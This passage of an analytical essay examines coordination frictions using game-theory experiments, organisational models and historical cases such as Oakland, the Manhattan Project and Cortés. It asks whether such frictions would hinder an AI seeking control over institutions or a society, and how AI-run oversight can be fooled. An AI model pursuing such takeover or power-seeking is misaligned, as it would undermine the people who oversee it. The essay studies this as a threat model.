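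Slow growth therefore seems to work only if newcomers know what the group has been doing, and even then it works about half the time. The samples are small. When Weber treated each session as one observation, the advantage over the groups that started large was one that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. In a companion experiment, he let four participants act as managers and decide how fast to expand. All four expanded too quickly, and effort dropped. Two of them started again, expanded more slowly, and built groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7.

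Groups sometimes learnt the wrong lesson from their own history. In one session the lowest choice happened to fall by one as the group grew, and several players came to expect another fall with each newcomer. They lowered their own choices in advance and so caused the fall they expected.

The game is an unusually harsh test of coordination because one careless player wipes out everyone else's effort, whereas in most real projects a slack colleague only slows things down. Players also can't talk to each other. Earlier studies that Weber cites found that large groups struggled even when they could communicate, but the economists Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann later found that groups of nine did far better when everyone could announce an intended choice beforehand.

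Raising rewards and letting people choose their groups can also help. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) let groups settle into low effort, then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort improved, and a small rise worked as well as a large one, which suggests the rise was mainly a signal to try again. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave their groups and let groups merge, in a game where larger groups could earn more. Most of their communities ended up with large groups working at or near full effort. These had formed around small groups that set the standard early.

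Mutual doubt is probably easier to resolve than a conflict of interest, because nobody loses when it is resolved. A person or machine that could speak to all the hunters at once, and be believed, could get them to stay at their posts without paying or threatening anyone. The difficulty is getting each hunter to believe the speaker and to know that the others do too.

### Seventy clearances

In 1965 the US Congress set up a public works programme to create jobs for the long-term unemployed. The agency in charge, the Economic Development Administration (EDA), chose Oakland, California, and had $23 million to spend there by 1966. The city's port was to build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to the airline World Airways, which would hire and help train local people, most of them from racial minorities. The EDA publicly promised 3,000 jobs.

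By the early 1970s the project had spent about $10 million and produced fewer than 100 jobs, hardly any of which went to the people it was meant to help. The port reported in 1968 that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned, and the EDA did not refuse the extra money until 1969. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans were not awarded until mid-1971. The training scheme needed approval from World Airways, two federal departments, California's employment department and the EDA itself. After nearly two years of talks, one of the federal departments vetoed it.

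The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky told this story in *Implementation* (1973) because the obvious explanations for failure seemed not to apply. According to O'Toole's summary of their case in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local people seemed favourable and there was little apparent conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". The project needed a great many clearances, which are agreements that a plan must get from individual participants before it can proceed, and maintaining those agreements also took work.

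Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances that the project needed. If each is equally likely to succeed and none affects the others, the chance of getting all 70 is the chance of getting one, raised to the 70th power. At 99 per cent each, the project has about a 49 per cent chance of going through. At 95 per cent each, the chance is about 3 per cent, and even 14 clearances would make failure more likely than success.

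The calculation is too pessimistic, because governments run plenty of programmes that need dozens of agreements, and many of them work. In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed out that it leaves out ways officials can improve their chances. They can ask again after a refusal, put several requests into one package, drop the parts of a plan that cause trouble, or start with the people most likely to agree so that the others feel safe joining.

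Asking again after a refusal greatly raises the chance of getting all 70 clearances. If each try has an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With up to three tries for each clearance, all 70 come through about 99 per cent of the time.

| Chance that a single request succeeds | All 70 succeed with one try each | With up to two tries | With up to three tries |
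|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |

Combining requests also helps. If an official can combine the 70 requests into seven packages of ten, and each package has the same 95 per cent chance of success as a single request, the plan has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding without any second tries. But one objectionable item may cause the other nine in its package to be rejected.

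Bowen's repeated tries can work when a refusal is accidental, as when a busy official misreads a proposal, but not when it is deliberate. If each of the 70 participants has a 1 per cent chance of being firmly opposed, whatever anybody offers, the plan's chance of success can't rise above 49 per cent, however often its supporters ask, unless they can bypass the people who object. At least some of the refusals in Oakland were deliberate. World Airways objected to any contract that would let the EDA reclaim its money if the airline failed to hire the right people, and in 1969 it replaced its hiring plan with a weaker one. The airline wanted a hangar, while the EDA wanted jobs for the unemployed, so part of what looked like the complexity of joint action was an ordinary agency problem.

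Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the range of probabilities that Pressman and Wildavsky used, and concluded that their model fits only one special case of how programmes get carried out. He also suggested that success may depend on the ties between organisations, which their model of separate yes-or-no decisions ignores. O'Toole remarks that Pressman and Wildavsky's book told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. The book's evidence is also a single famous failure, which isn't enough to estimate how often projects fail.

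The arithmetic is more useful for showing what makes a plan fragile. A plan should usually succeed if it needs few clearances, the participants are friendly and there is time for second attempts, but it may fail if it has to get past determined opponents or can't survive delay. Even if everybody agrees, getting the 70 clearances one after another, at a month each, would take almost six years. An AI that had designed the Oakland project would have needed the same approvals from the same offices, unless it could change who had to give them.

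### More people, more pairs

In a group without a central authority, members also have to keep each other informed. The twenty café managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example form 190 pairs who could talk to each other. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so doubling the group to 40 gives 780, about four times as many.

The time each person spends coordinating grows more slowly than the group's total, but it soon becomes too much. If every pair needs half an hour a week to keep their plans in line, each member of a group of 20 spends nine and a half hours a week talking. In a group of 80, each member spends nearly 40 hours, a full working week.

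Few groups try to keep every link open. A hundred people form 4,950 possible pairs, but if they split into ten teams of ten and each team sends one representative to meet the others, they need only 495 links. This reduction depends on dividing the work so that people in different teams seldom need each other. Information that must cross between teams passes through representatives, who may garble or slant it just as the middle layers of a hierarchy do. The formula counts the links needed for everyone to talk to everyone, so it is a poor estimate of the communication burden in a well-designed group.

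### Facts that stay with one person

Even a small group of honest people talking face to face can fail to use what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. The full information favoured one candidate, who had eight good points to each rival's four. When every student read all of it, 83 per cent of groups picked that candidate.

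Stasser and Titus divided the same information among the members of other groups. Each student read only two of the best candidate's eight good points, so a rival could look better to each of them. The four students could have identified the best candidate by combining what they had read, but only 18 per cent of these groups picked that candidate.

Nobody in these groups had a reason to lie. Part of the explanation is probability, which Stasser and Titus later set out as a formula. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. A fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴), because it comes up unless all four leave it out. The discussion therefore goes over what everybody already knew. People also tend to argue for the candidate they preferred at the start, and in the divided groups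 they had formed that preference from a misleading sample of the facts.

The result has held up well. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppi Leigh McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups were about eight times less likely to choose the best answer when members held different pieces of the information. The experiments make failure more likely than it would usually be, because the researchers arrange the facts so that everyone's first impression is wrong. In ordinary decisions, the shared facts often point to the right answer, so a group loses little if it never hears the rest.

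These experiments also weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. When the right decision depends on combining several people's knowledge, someone has to realise that a fact is worth mentioning, but the person who has it may not know that the others lack it.

### Bad arrangements that no one can leave alone

Besides failing to start something new, groups can get stuck in an existing arrangement that nearly all their members dislike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote a short book about this, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). An equilibrium here is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Two examples are both crews overfishing the lake and all 15 members of a group picking 1.

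One of the book's examples is academic publishing. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities look for those journals when they hire, and universities look for them because the best researchers publish there. Someone could start a cheaper and better-run journal, but a young researcher who published in it would risk their career, and a university that ignored prestige would find it harder to tell good candidates from bad ones. Anyone who switched alone would be worse off, even though everyone might be happier if they all switched together.

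Yudkowsky attributes these failures to three causes. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. They may be unable to get reliable information from those who have it. Or a system may be broken in several places at once, so that repairing one of them achieves nothing. For example, someone who fixed the journals would still have to fix the hiring committees. This last cause is the most discouraging for a reformer, because a good idea, money and even one powerful ally may not be enough.

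The book argues mainly from examples and reasoning, and it is easy to pick examples of problems that have persisted. Some groups do manage to act together. In 2015 all the editors of *Lingua*, a leading linguistics journal, resigned over its publisher's prices and terms and started a new journal, *Glossa*, with the goodwill of most of their authors. They could do this because a few dozen people who knew each other controlled much of what made the old journal prestigious. The publisher found new editors and *Lingua* carried on, so the change was limited to a small part of linguistics.

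Martin Sustrik, a programmer who writes on the forum LessWrong, responded to Yudkowsky's pessimism by citing Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources themselves. In one of her cases, about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting over the best spots. Over roughly ten years of trial and error, they developed a system of drawing lots each September for named fishing sites. Each boat then moves one site along every day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. The scheme needs hardly any policing because a fisher who finds someone else in his place notices immediately, and the others back him up.

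Ostrom's long-lasting cases ranged from about 50 people to 15,000, which is strong evidence that large groups don't always need a ruler. But she chose many of them because they had lasted, and she also described communities that failed. In the successful ones, members usually knew who belonged, could see what the others were doing and expected to live side by side for decades. Alanya's fishers had all of these advantages and still needed ten years to work out a system for sharing fishing sites.

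## Can any way of organising avoid both problems?

Like the café franchise, any large company has to balance using local knowledge against coordinating its branches. Experienced people disagree about how. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that coordination required a hierarchy of managers, without which a large company was little more than a federation of separate offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for decades, gave his divisions wide authority and set up committees where their managers could talk to each other.

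### When head office should decide

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models this choice mathematically. Suppose a firm sells fridges in two countries and has a division in each. Only the local manager knows what height of fridge customers in that country want. A division loses money if its fridge is the wrong height. Both divisions also lose money if their fridges differ, because the firm then has to make two sets of parts.

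If division 1 makes fridges of height *d*₁, its customers want height *θ*₁, and division 2 makes fridges of height *d*₂, then division 1 loses

(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

The number *δ* measures how much matching matters compared with suiting local customers. Each manager in the model also has a bias, *λ*, the weight she puts on her own division's profits. It runs from ½, if she cares equally about both divisions, to 1, if she cares only about her own.

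Under centralisation, the managers report to a head office, which sets both heights to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, they tell each other what their customers want, and then each sets one height. Nobody can check what a manager says, so their messages are cheap talk of the kind Crawford and Sobel studied.

Managers exaggerate under both arrangements. Say everyone expects customers to want fridges of about 170 cm, but one manager learns that hers want 180. If *δ* is 1 and she reports this honestly, head office will on average choose 176 for her country, as a compromise with the other country. If she cares only about her own division, she would like head office to believe that her customers want 185, because it would then choose 179. She has more reason to exaggerate to the other manager, who ignores her division's losses when he chooses the height of his fridges. She would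 like him to believe that her customers want 200, because he would then make his fridges about 180 cm to match hers.

The managers therefore tell head office more of the truth than they tell each other, but this advantage shrinks as matching becomes more important. If *δ* rises to 10, head office pays less attention to local tastes, so she would like it to believe 189 instead of 185. The other manager is now keen to match her and needs less persuading, so the figure she would like him to believe falls from 200 to 191.

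As with the regional manager's stock requests, listeners learn only a range that contains the truth. That range is narrow for ordinary markets and wide for unusual ones, where local knowledge matters most.

Alonso and colleagues conclude that the divisions should make the decisions when matching matters little, however selfish the managers are, or when *λ* is below 17/28 (about 0.61), however much matching matters. A manager at that limit values £1 for her own division as much as £1.55 for the other. Head office should make the decisions only if the managers are strongly biased and matching is important.

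Decentralisation can work better than centralisation even when coordination matters a great deal. Mildly biased managers who badly need to match each other's decisions will tell each other nearly as much as they would tell head office, and they know their own markets better than head office does.

Even a head office that knew both markets perfectly would lose something by compromising between them. The table uses the model's formulas to show how much the average loss under each arrangement exceeds this loss.

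| Managers' bias (*λ*) | Importance of matching (*δ*) | Extra loss if head office decides | Extra loss if divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (care only about own division) | 0.1 | 16% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 15% | 22% |
| 0.6 (mildly biased) | 1 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5.3% | 5.2% |

With mildly biased managers, decentralisation does better by half a percentage point or less, so it hardly matters who decides. The size of the bias matters much more. When *δ* is 1, reducing it cuts the extra loss from 15 per cent to about 5 per cent if head office decides, and from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent if the divisions do.

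The history of General Motors fits this result. Before 1918, its division managers had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, whatever the company as a whole earned, so a manager could gain by acting against the company's interests. Sloan's committees helped the managers share information, but he thought a new bonus plan, which also rewarded people for the company's overall profit, had done almost as much to make decentralisation work. In the early 1990s the oil company BP split its exploration business into almost 50 units and had a similar problem, with unit heads looking after only their own results. It responded by setting up groups where they could exchange ideas and by promoting people partly for helping other units. Alonso and colleagues offer both cases as informal evidence, and they knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions.

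Their model overstates how well head office would perform by assuming that it has no interests of its own and has time to absorb every report. A real head office with 50 divisions would probably need extra layers of managers, which would cause some control loss. The model also overstates how well the divisions would perform by having them decide simultaneously. A manager who can act first will suit her own customers and leave the other manager to adjust. When one manager acts first, head office does better than the divisions whenever matching matters enough, although the divisions still do better if their bias is small enough.

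### Speed against resistance to mistakes

The fridge managers deliberately misreport what they know. In *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, Veetil (2017) simulated a group whose members are honest but make mistakes. Each member has a number, and the group has to line up in numerical order. In the centralised version, everyone tells a coordinator their number, and the coordinator sends them to the matching place in the line, or to the nearest free place if that one is taken. In the decentralised version, neighbours repeatedly compare numbers and swap places if they seem to be in the wrong order. In both versions, members sometimes give a random number instead of their own.

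The coordinator finished in a single round. The decentralised groups had 1,000 rounds, and by the end they were in better order on average, with results that varied less between runs. When members made mistakes a tenth of the time, larger groups needed more rounds to overtake the coordinator.

Mistakes did more damage in the centralised version because they spread. If member 3 tells the coordinator "5", it takes member 5's place. Member 5 may then have to take member 7's place, and so on. A wrong answer to a neighbour puts only two members out of order, and a later comparison can correct that.

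The test was rather unfair to the coordinator, who heard each number once while the neighbours compared theirs repeatedly. Suppose the coordinator spent three rounds asking everyone for their number and accepted any answer a member gave at least twice. If each answer has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the coordinator would get the correct number 97 per cent of the time. Asking again wouldn't help if a member misremembered its number and gave the same wrong answer every time.

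Veetil suggests that the need for speed explains why most cities have one fire department but many housing agencies, and why governments take central control of their economies in wartime. The simulation tests neither explanation, but both are plausible. A government that centralises for speed also risks having one mistake affect the whole country, as happened with China's grain quotas.

### Why one firm doesn't employ everybody

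Market economies combine the two ways of organising, with managers giving orders inside firms and prices guiding the trade between them. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked what determines which one is used. Buyers in a market have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, which costs money. A firm avoids much of this by hiring people who agree to follow orders within certain limits. If firms save money in this way, why doesn't one big firm produce everything?

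Coase answered that managing also has costs, which rise as a firm grows. The person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use people and materials, especially when the firm's activities are far apart or unlike each other. A large firm may also have to pay more for some of what it needs, for instance because some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. A firm therefore grows until managing one more activity would cost as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm.

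For example, suppose a furniture maker spends £1,000 a year on finding and haggling with a supplier for each task it buys in. Managing one task itself would cost £200 a year, and each further task would cost £200 more to manage than the one before. It should do four tasks itself and buy in the rest, except that the fifth costs the same either way. If new software halves the cost of managing, the break-even point moves from the fifth task to the tenth. If the software instead halves the cost of finding and haggling with suppliers, the break-even point falls to between the second and third. If it halves both, the firm stays the same size.

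Coase made this point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, similarly argues that people misunderstand Coase when they cite him to predict that information technology will shrink firms.

A firm can also influence much more than the limit on its size would suggest. A supermarket chain can change what thousands of farms grow without employing any farmers. Coase explained why one organisation can't manage everything itself, but an organisation with enough money can buy much of the rest from others.

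### An atomic bomb in under three years

If frictions held every actor back about equally, small groups would rarely make large changes quickly. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a well-known exception. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height.

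The project had many information frictions, and Groves created some of them on purpose. To keep the bomb secret, he let most workers know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Tennessee were handling the material dangerously because nobody had told them how little of it could start a chain reaction when mixed with water. They redesigned the plant after he explained the danger. At the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they discuss their work across groups.

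Groves could also override people who refused to cooperate. When the head of the War Production Board objected to giving him the right to claim top priority for scarce materials, Groves threatened to tell the president that the board was obstructing the project, and the official gave in and signed. The agency behind the Oakland hangar also had money, but no comparable way to make the airline or the other federal departments agree.

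Ample money also let the project try several methods at once. Nobody knew which way of producing material for the bomb would work, so Groves built huge plants for different methods instead of waiting to see which was best. If three methods each have an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88 per cent. The goal was also easy to check, since nobody could fake a bomb's explosion the way a province could report a harvest that did not exist.

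However, Groves began with the resources and authority of a government at war, so his success is weak evidence about what an outsider could do.

### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés was much closer to an outsider. He sailed from Cuba to Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. People who worry that a small force, or an AI, could take over a much larger society often cite him as a precedent.

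Local allies made up at least 97% of the attackers at the final siege of the Aztecs, where Cortés had roughly 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards and between 50,000 and 200,000 allies. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* (2024) attributes Spanish victories in the region to European diseases, divisions among the native peoples, and above all these allies. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

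Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, so he did not have to persuade them to want the Aztecs gone. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but chose to continue the alliance. Smallpox then spread through Tenochtitlan and killed the new emperor.

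Cortés may have helped his allies partly by solving a coordination problem known as a stag hunt. A town that rebelled alone could expect the Aztecs to crush it, but rebellion became safer as others joined. Several cities near the capital changed sides before or during the siege. If he did help in this way, a small group can have a large effect when many people already want the same thing and each is waiting for the others to act.

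The Spaniards also used existing institutions. According to *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992), their standard method from the Canary Islands onwards was to capture the local ruler and govern through him and his nobles. This meant they didn't have to build their own hierarchy in a country whose languages few of them could speak. The method worked best where a hierarchy already collected tribute and organised labour.

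Frictions among the Spaniards themselves were severe. Expeditions had no military ranks or serious training, and their members served for a share of the proceeds. Kicza found that leaders could count on cooperation when the men faced a common threat or expected to become rich. When an expedition had little success, the men rebelled or went off on their own. Several early expeditions to Paraguay split into factions that fought each other and deposed or killed their governors.

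The people who sent these expeditions had an agency problem too. Once an expedition found somewhere rich, its members usually disowned the governor who had authorised it and asked the king to recognise their own leader instead. Cortés did this to the governor of Cuba. The king gained an empire, but Cortés had almost complete authority in Mexico until a royal court arrived in 1528. The first viceroy followed in 1535.

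The Aztec state also fell much faster than the Spaniards gained control of its former territory. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis* describes the wider conquest as piecemeal and incomplete. The Spaniards took decades to subdue the outlying regions, and most of the peoples who agreed to pay tribute did not consider themselves conquered. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a few outsiders can destroy a government than that they can control a society.

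### Counting the failures

These cases are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. In 1527 Pánfilo de Narváez set out from Spain to settle Florida with about 600 people, more than Cortés had at the start. Four survivors reached Mexico City in 1536. Most members of Pedro de Mendoza's expedition to the River Plate died within a year from hunger, disease or attacks. Abulafia (2025), reviewing a book by the historian Simon Park, writes that Park aims to recast early European exploration as a story of disasters. Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War also failed, and its rival research groups competed for scarce uranium and heavy water. But it had far less money than the American programme, so poor coordination alone can't explain its failure.

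We can't infer from two successes how often such ventures succeed, but even one success disproves the claim that frictions always prevent a small group from causing a large change. A low success rate is less reassuring if many people try. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64 per cent. The real chance could be lower, because defenders learn from failed attempts, or higher, because later attackers also learn from them.

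### What makes frictions weaker

No arrangement in these models or cases removes both kinds of friction, but some conditions make both much weaker. People report more honestly and coordinate better when they gain from the success of the whole venture, as they did under General Motors' bonus plan and on Spanish expeditions that were doing well. A leader needs to rely less on reports when anyone can check the result. Spare money and time allow second attempts, which matter most when failures are accidental.

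Deliberate refusals are harder to overcome. Groves had the president's backing, so he could go over the heads of people who objected. Cortés had no such authority over anyone in Mexico, and he needed an already divided society and a large army that wanted to fight on his side. An actor with neither advantage would be in much the same position as the officials in Oakland.

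## Would AI solve the information problem at the top?

Long before AI was useful to planners, they hoped computers would solve their information problem. Oskar Lange, whose scheme Hayek had attacked, later suggested that a computer could solve a planned economy's equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network covering the whole Soviet Union, but the authorities balked at the cost. Faster arithmetic might not have helped much, since the computers would still have relied on whatever figures the factories reported.

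Modern AI can take in much that those figures left out, such as recorded conversations and video of people at work, and it can read far more than any minister. If that is enough to give a leader an accurate picture, one of the main reasons to expect institutions to slow an AI down disappears.

### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the case for AI with a model of their café franchise, reduced to a head office and two managers. The three must agree on who owns the premises and the ovens. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything a manager might do to improve her café, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. The three bargain over the profits after she has made that effort, so she will make less of it if she expects to bargain from a weak position.

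Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value to settle the bargaining. This standard formula pays each party what it would add if the parties joined the business one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A manager gets a third of what her effort adds when all three work together, a sixth of what it adds when she works with head office alone, and half of what it adds when she works by herself.

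Two numbers then matter. The coordination gain, *λ*, is how many times more her effort is worth when head office directs both cafés instead of just hers. Her local autonomy, *α*, is the share of her effort's value she could still get without head office.

Suppose an extra day spent learning local tastes adds £12 to profits when she works with head office on her own café, and £6 when she works by herself, so *α* is ½. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of the £12 and half of the £6, which makes £5. If head office owns both cafés, she has nothing to run by herself, but head office can coordinate them, so she gets a sixth of £12 × *λ*, or £2 × *λ*. (Her third of what all three produce together is the same in both cases.) Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if *λ* is above 2.5. For other values of *α*, the condition is

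*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination justifies central ownership. If they do just as well alone, coordination has to more than quadruple the value of their effort. Central ownership can also be the better choice when *λ* is somewhat lower, because it always gives head office more reason to invest.

The result reverses if managers cannot pass on what they know. Suppose a café's ovens are useless to anyone who lacks its manager's knowledge. Even if head office owns both cafés, one stands idle when head office works with only the other's manager, so there is nothing to coordinate. A manager's extra day earns her £2 under central ownership and £5 if she owns the café. Head office has the same incentive to invest either way, so the managers should own the cafés however large *λ* is, which formalizes Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on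 the spot.

### What AI would change

If AI can record what a manager knows, head office can acquire her knowledge along with her ovens, and the first condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that learns from transcripts, experts' eye movements at work and data sent back by fleets of vehicles. They argue that Walmart's analysts, with data from every till, can now know more than a shopkeeper about which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, although the shopkeeper once knew this better than any distant executive.

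AI also raises the amount that head office can take in. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* cafés, of which head office has time to deal with only *K*. With equally productive managers, central ownership wins if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With twenty cafés and an *α* of ½, coordination has to make effort more than six times as valuable if head office can deal with only five cafés. Just over three times is enough if it can deal with ten, and about 1.6 times if it can deal with all twenty.

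Nobody has put real values of *λ* and *α* into these formulas, so they give the direction of AI's effect but not its size. Even the direction is open to dispute. Goldfarb (*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*) points out that a franchise's head office also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the local decisions. If AI makes head office's tacit knowledge portable, a café owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but expect the centre to keep its advantage where the cafés depend heavily on each other.

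Goldfarb agrees that AI can make tacit knowledge portable, and expects many more people to benefit from it. This would not make an AI at the centre any less well informed, but if it wanted control, it might face more capable rivals.

### Cookies and supermarkets

Some head offices took over local decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much.

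Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect these cases to a wider trend toward larger firms. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

The two company histories are good evidence that central control becomes practical once head office has good data. The market shares are weaker evidence, because a big chain can still let its branch managers make decisions, and small shops may have lost market share for other reasons, such as the low prices that chains can demand from suppliers. Decisions about baking times and stock levels are also routine, and routine decisions are probably the easiest to centralise. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that central control works well for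 standardised work but does badly when technology is changing and nobody knows what will succeed. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but its centrally run electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect some decisions to stay local. People may still handle rare cases better than software that has seen few examples of them. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and the public may insist on a human judge even where the law doesn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

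### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A head office can only collect knowledge that somebody already has. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 even though it kept finding no demand in its own surveys for a tape player that couldn't record. Better analysis of the surveys would not have helped, since people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed.

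This does limit what data can do, but it doesn't favour local decisions as clearly as the essay suggests. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, overrode the rest of the company when he insisted on the Walkman. An AI in charge of a firm could also back a guess, or try a product in ten shops before selling it in a thousand. It would have to wait for customers to respond, as Morita did, though it might run many more trials at once.

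The essay also describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last year, though she couldn't list these cues if asked. Software trained on the bank's files would miss most of them, because someone decided long ago to record the accounts but not how borrowers behave in person. The essay grants that self-driving cars have mastered a tacit skill, but argues that social judgement is different in kind, since the manager has her own reputation at stake and belongs to the community she lends to.

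The point about missing records is the stronger half of this argument. The bank needs to know who will repay, whether or not its software shares the manager's experience, and it can eventually check each forecast against what the borrower did. An AI that spoke to borrowers itself could also ask a follow-up question when an answer sounded odd, which a program that only reads old files cannot do.

Some people inside the AI industry side with Hayek. DBx (2026), a post on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the AI company Thinking Machines describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The company expects a central AI to have the same trouble collecting it as human planners had. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay thought such arguments rule out a completely planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's. That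 seems right, and an AI seeking control would not need to plan everything, only to know enough about the particular institutions it depended on.

### Staff who know the software is watching

People change what they write when they know who will read it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi consider what would happen if senior Chinese officials used AI-written reports to judge their juniors. The junior officials could order their staff to fill the files with documents that make their bosses look good to the AI. Farrell and Shalizi expect the old contest between senior and junior officials over statistics to continue in this form, and don't predict who would win. Frey describes a simpler case, in which Chinese officials who wanted higher patent counts flooded the registries with low-value filings.

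Faking one number is much easier than faking a complete set of records. County officials who invent a record harvest would also have to invent matching lorry journeys, fertiliser purchases and electricity bills. An AI could cross-check these for every county in the country, which no human inspectorate has the time to do. But county officials can use AI too, and a good language model would make their forged records consistent. The centre's advantage would then come from evidence that local officials can't alter, such as satellite images or a bank's own ledgers.

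Staff can also deliberately withhold what they know. *Hivemind* (2026) treats this hoarding of tacit knowledge as an old problem in organisations and proposes a decentralised remedy, in which each employee has an AI agent that shares the employee's knowledge only with agents it has reason to trust. So far there is only a proof of concept, which shows that the software works but not that people would share more. The design assumes that people share more willingly when no central administrator controls access. If so, staff would share less with an AI that reports to the boss.

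The café model implies a slower loss. Once head office owns everything a manager learns, she loses the fallback income that rewarded her for learning it. AI may capture what she already knows but leave her with little reason to learn more. That would hurt head office unless its AI could study the neighbourhood without her.

### What frightened people tell an autocrat's AI

Fear makes people hide even more. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI could weaken autocracies by feeding rulers' own ideology back to them and hiding the errors that result. Farrell later wrote on the blog Crooked Timber that these were only "plausibility claims", and recommended the work of the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had independently made a similar argument and tested it on data.

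Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* starts from the fact that a government needs examples of dissent to train software that detects it. Suppose 10,000 people in a city are angry with the government. Under mild repression, 3,000 of them say so online, while under harsh repression only 100 do. The software then has only 100 examples of dissent to learn from, and it learns to classify the other 9,900 people as content because their posts look like everybody else's. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Yang found that AI was less accurate at censorship where past censorship and repression had been greater, and that its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought.

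*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that even good software leaves a ruler to choose between missing plotters and flagging innocent people. In a country of ten million where 1,000 people are planning an uprising, a sensitive setting might catch 900 of them but also flag one in a hundred of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people. A less sensitive setting might flag only 10,000 innocent people but miss half of the plotters. Arresting innocent people creates new enemies, and the ruler may end up switching back and forth between the two settings.

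Rulers have ways to reduce these problems. Yang and a co-author note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies, where people speak more freely, can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. More accurate software would also flag fewer innocent people for each plotter it caught. Self-censorship hides opinions much better than it hides everyday activity. Citizens who dare not criticise the government still buy bread and drive to work, so an AI could track the food supply closely while misjudging how near the country was to revolt.

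An AI seeking power would have the information problem only to the extent that it ruled by fear. If people used it willingly and told it what they wanted, it might know more about public opinion than any government has. But if it began to threaten them, they would have the same reasons to mislead it as they would a dictator.

### What a summary leaves out

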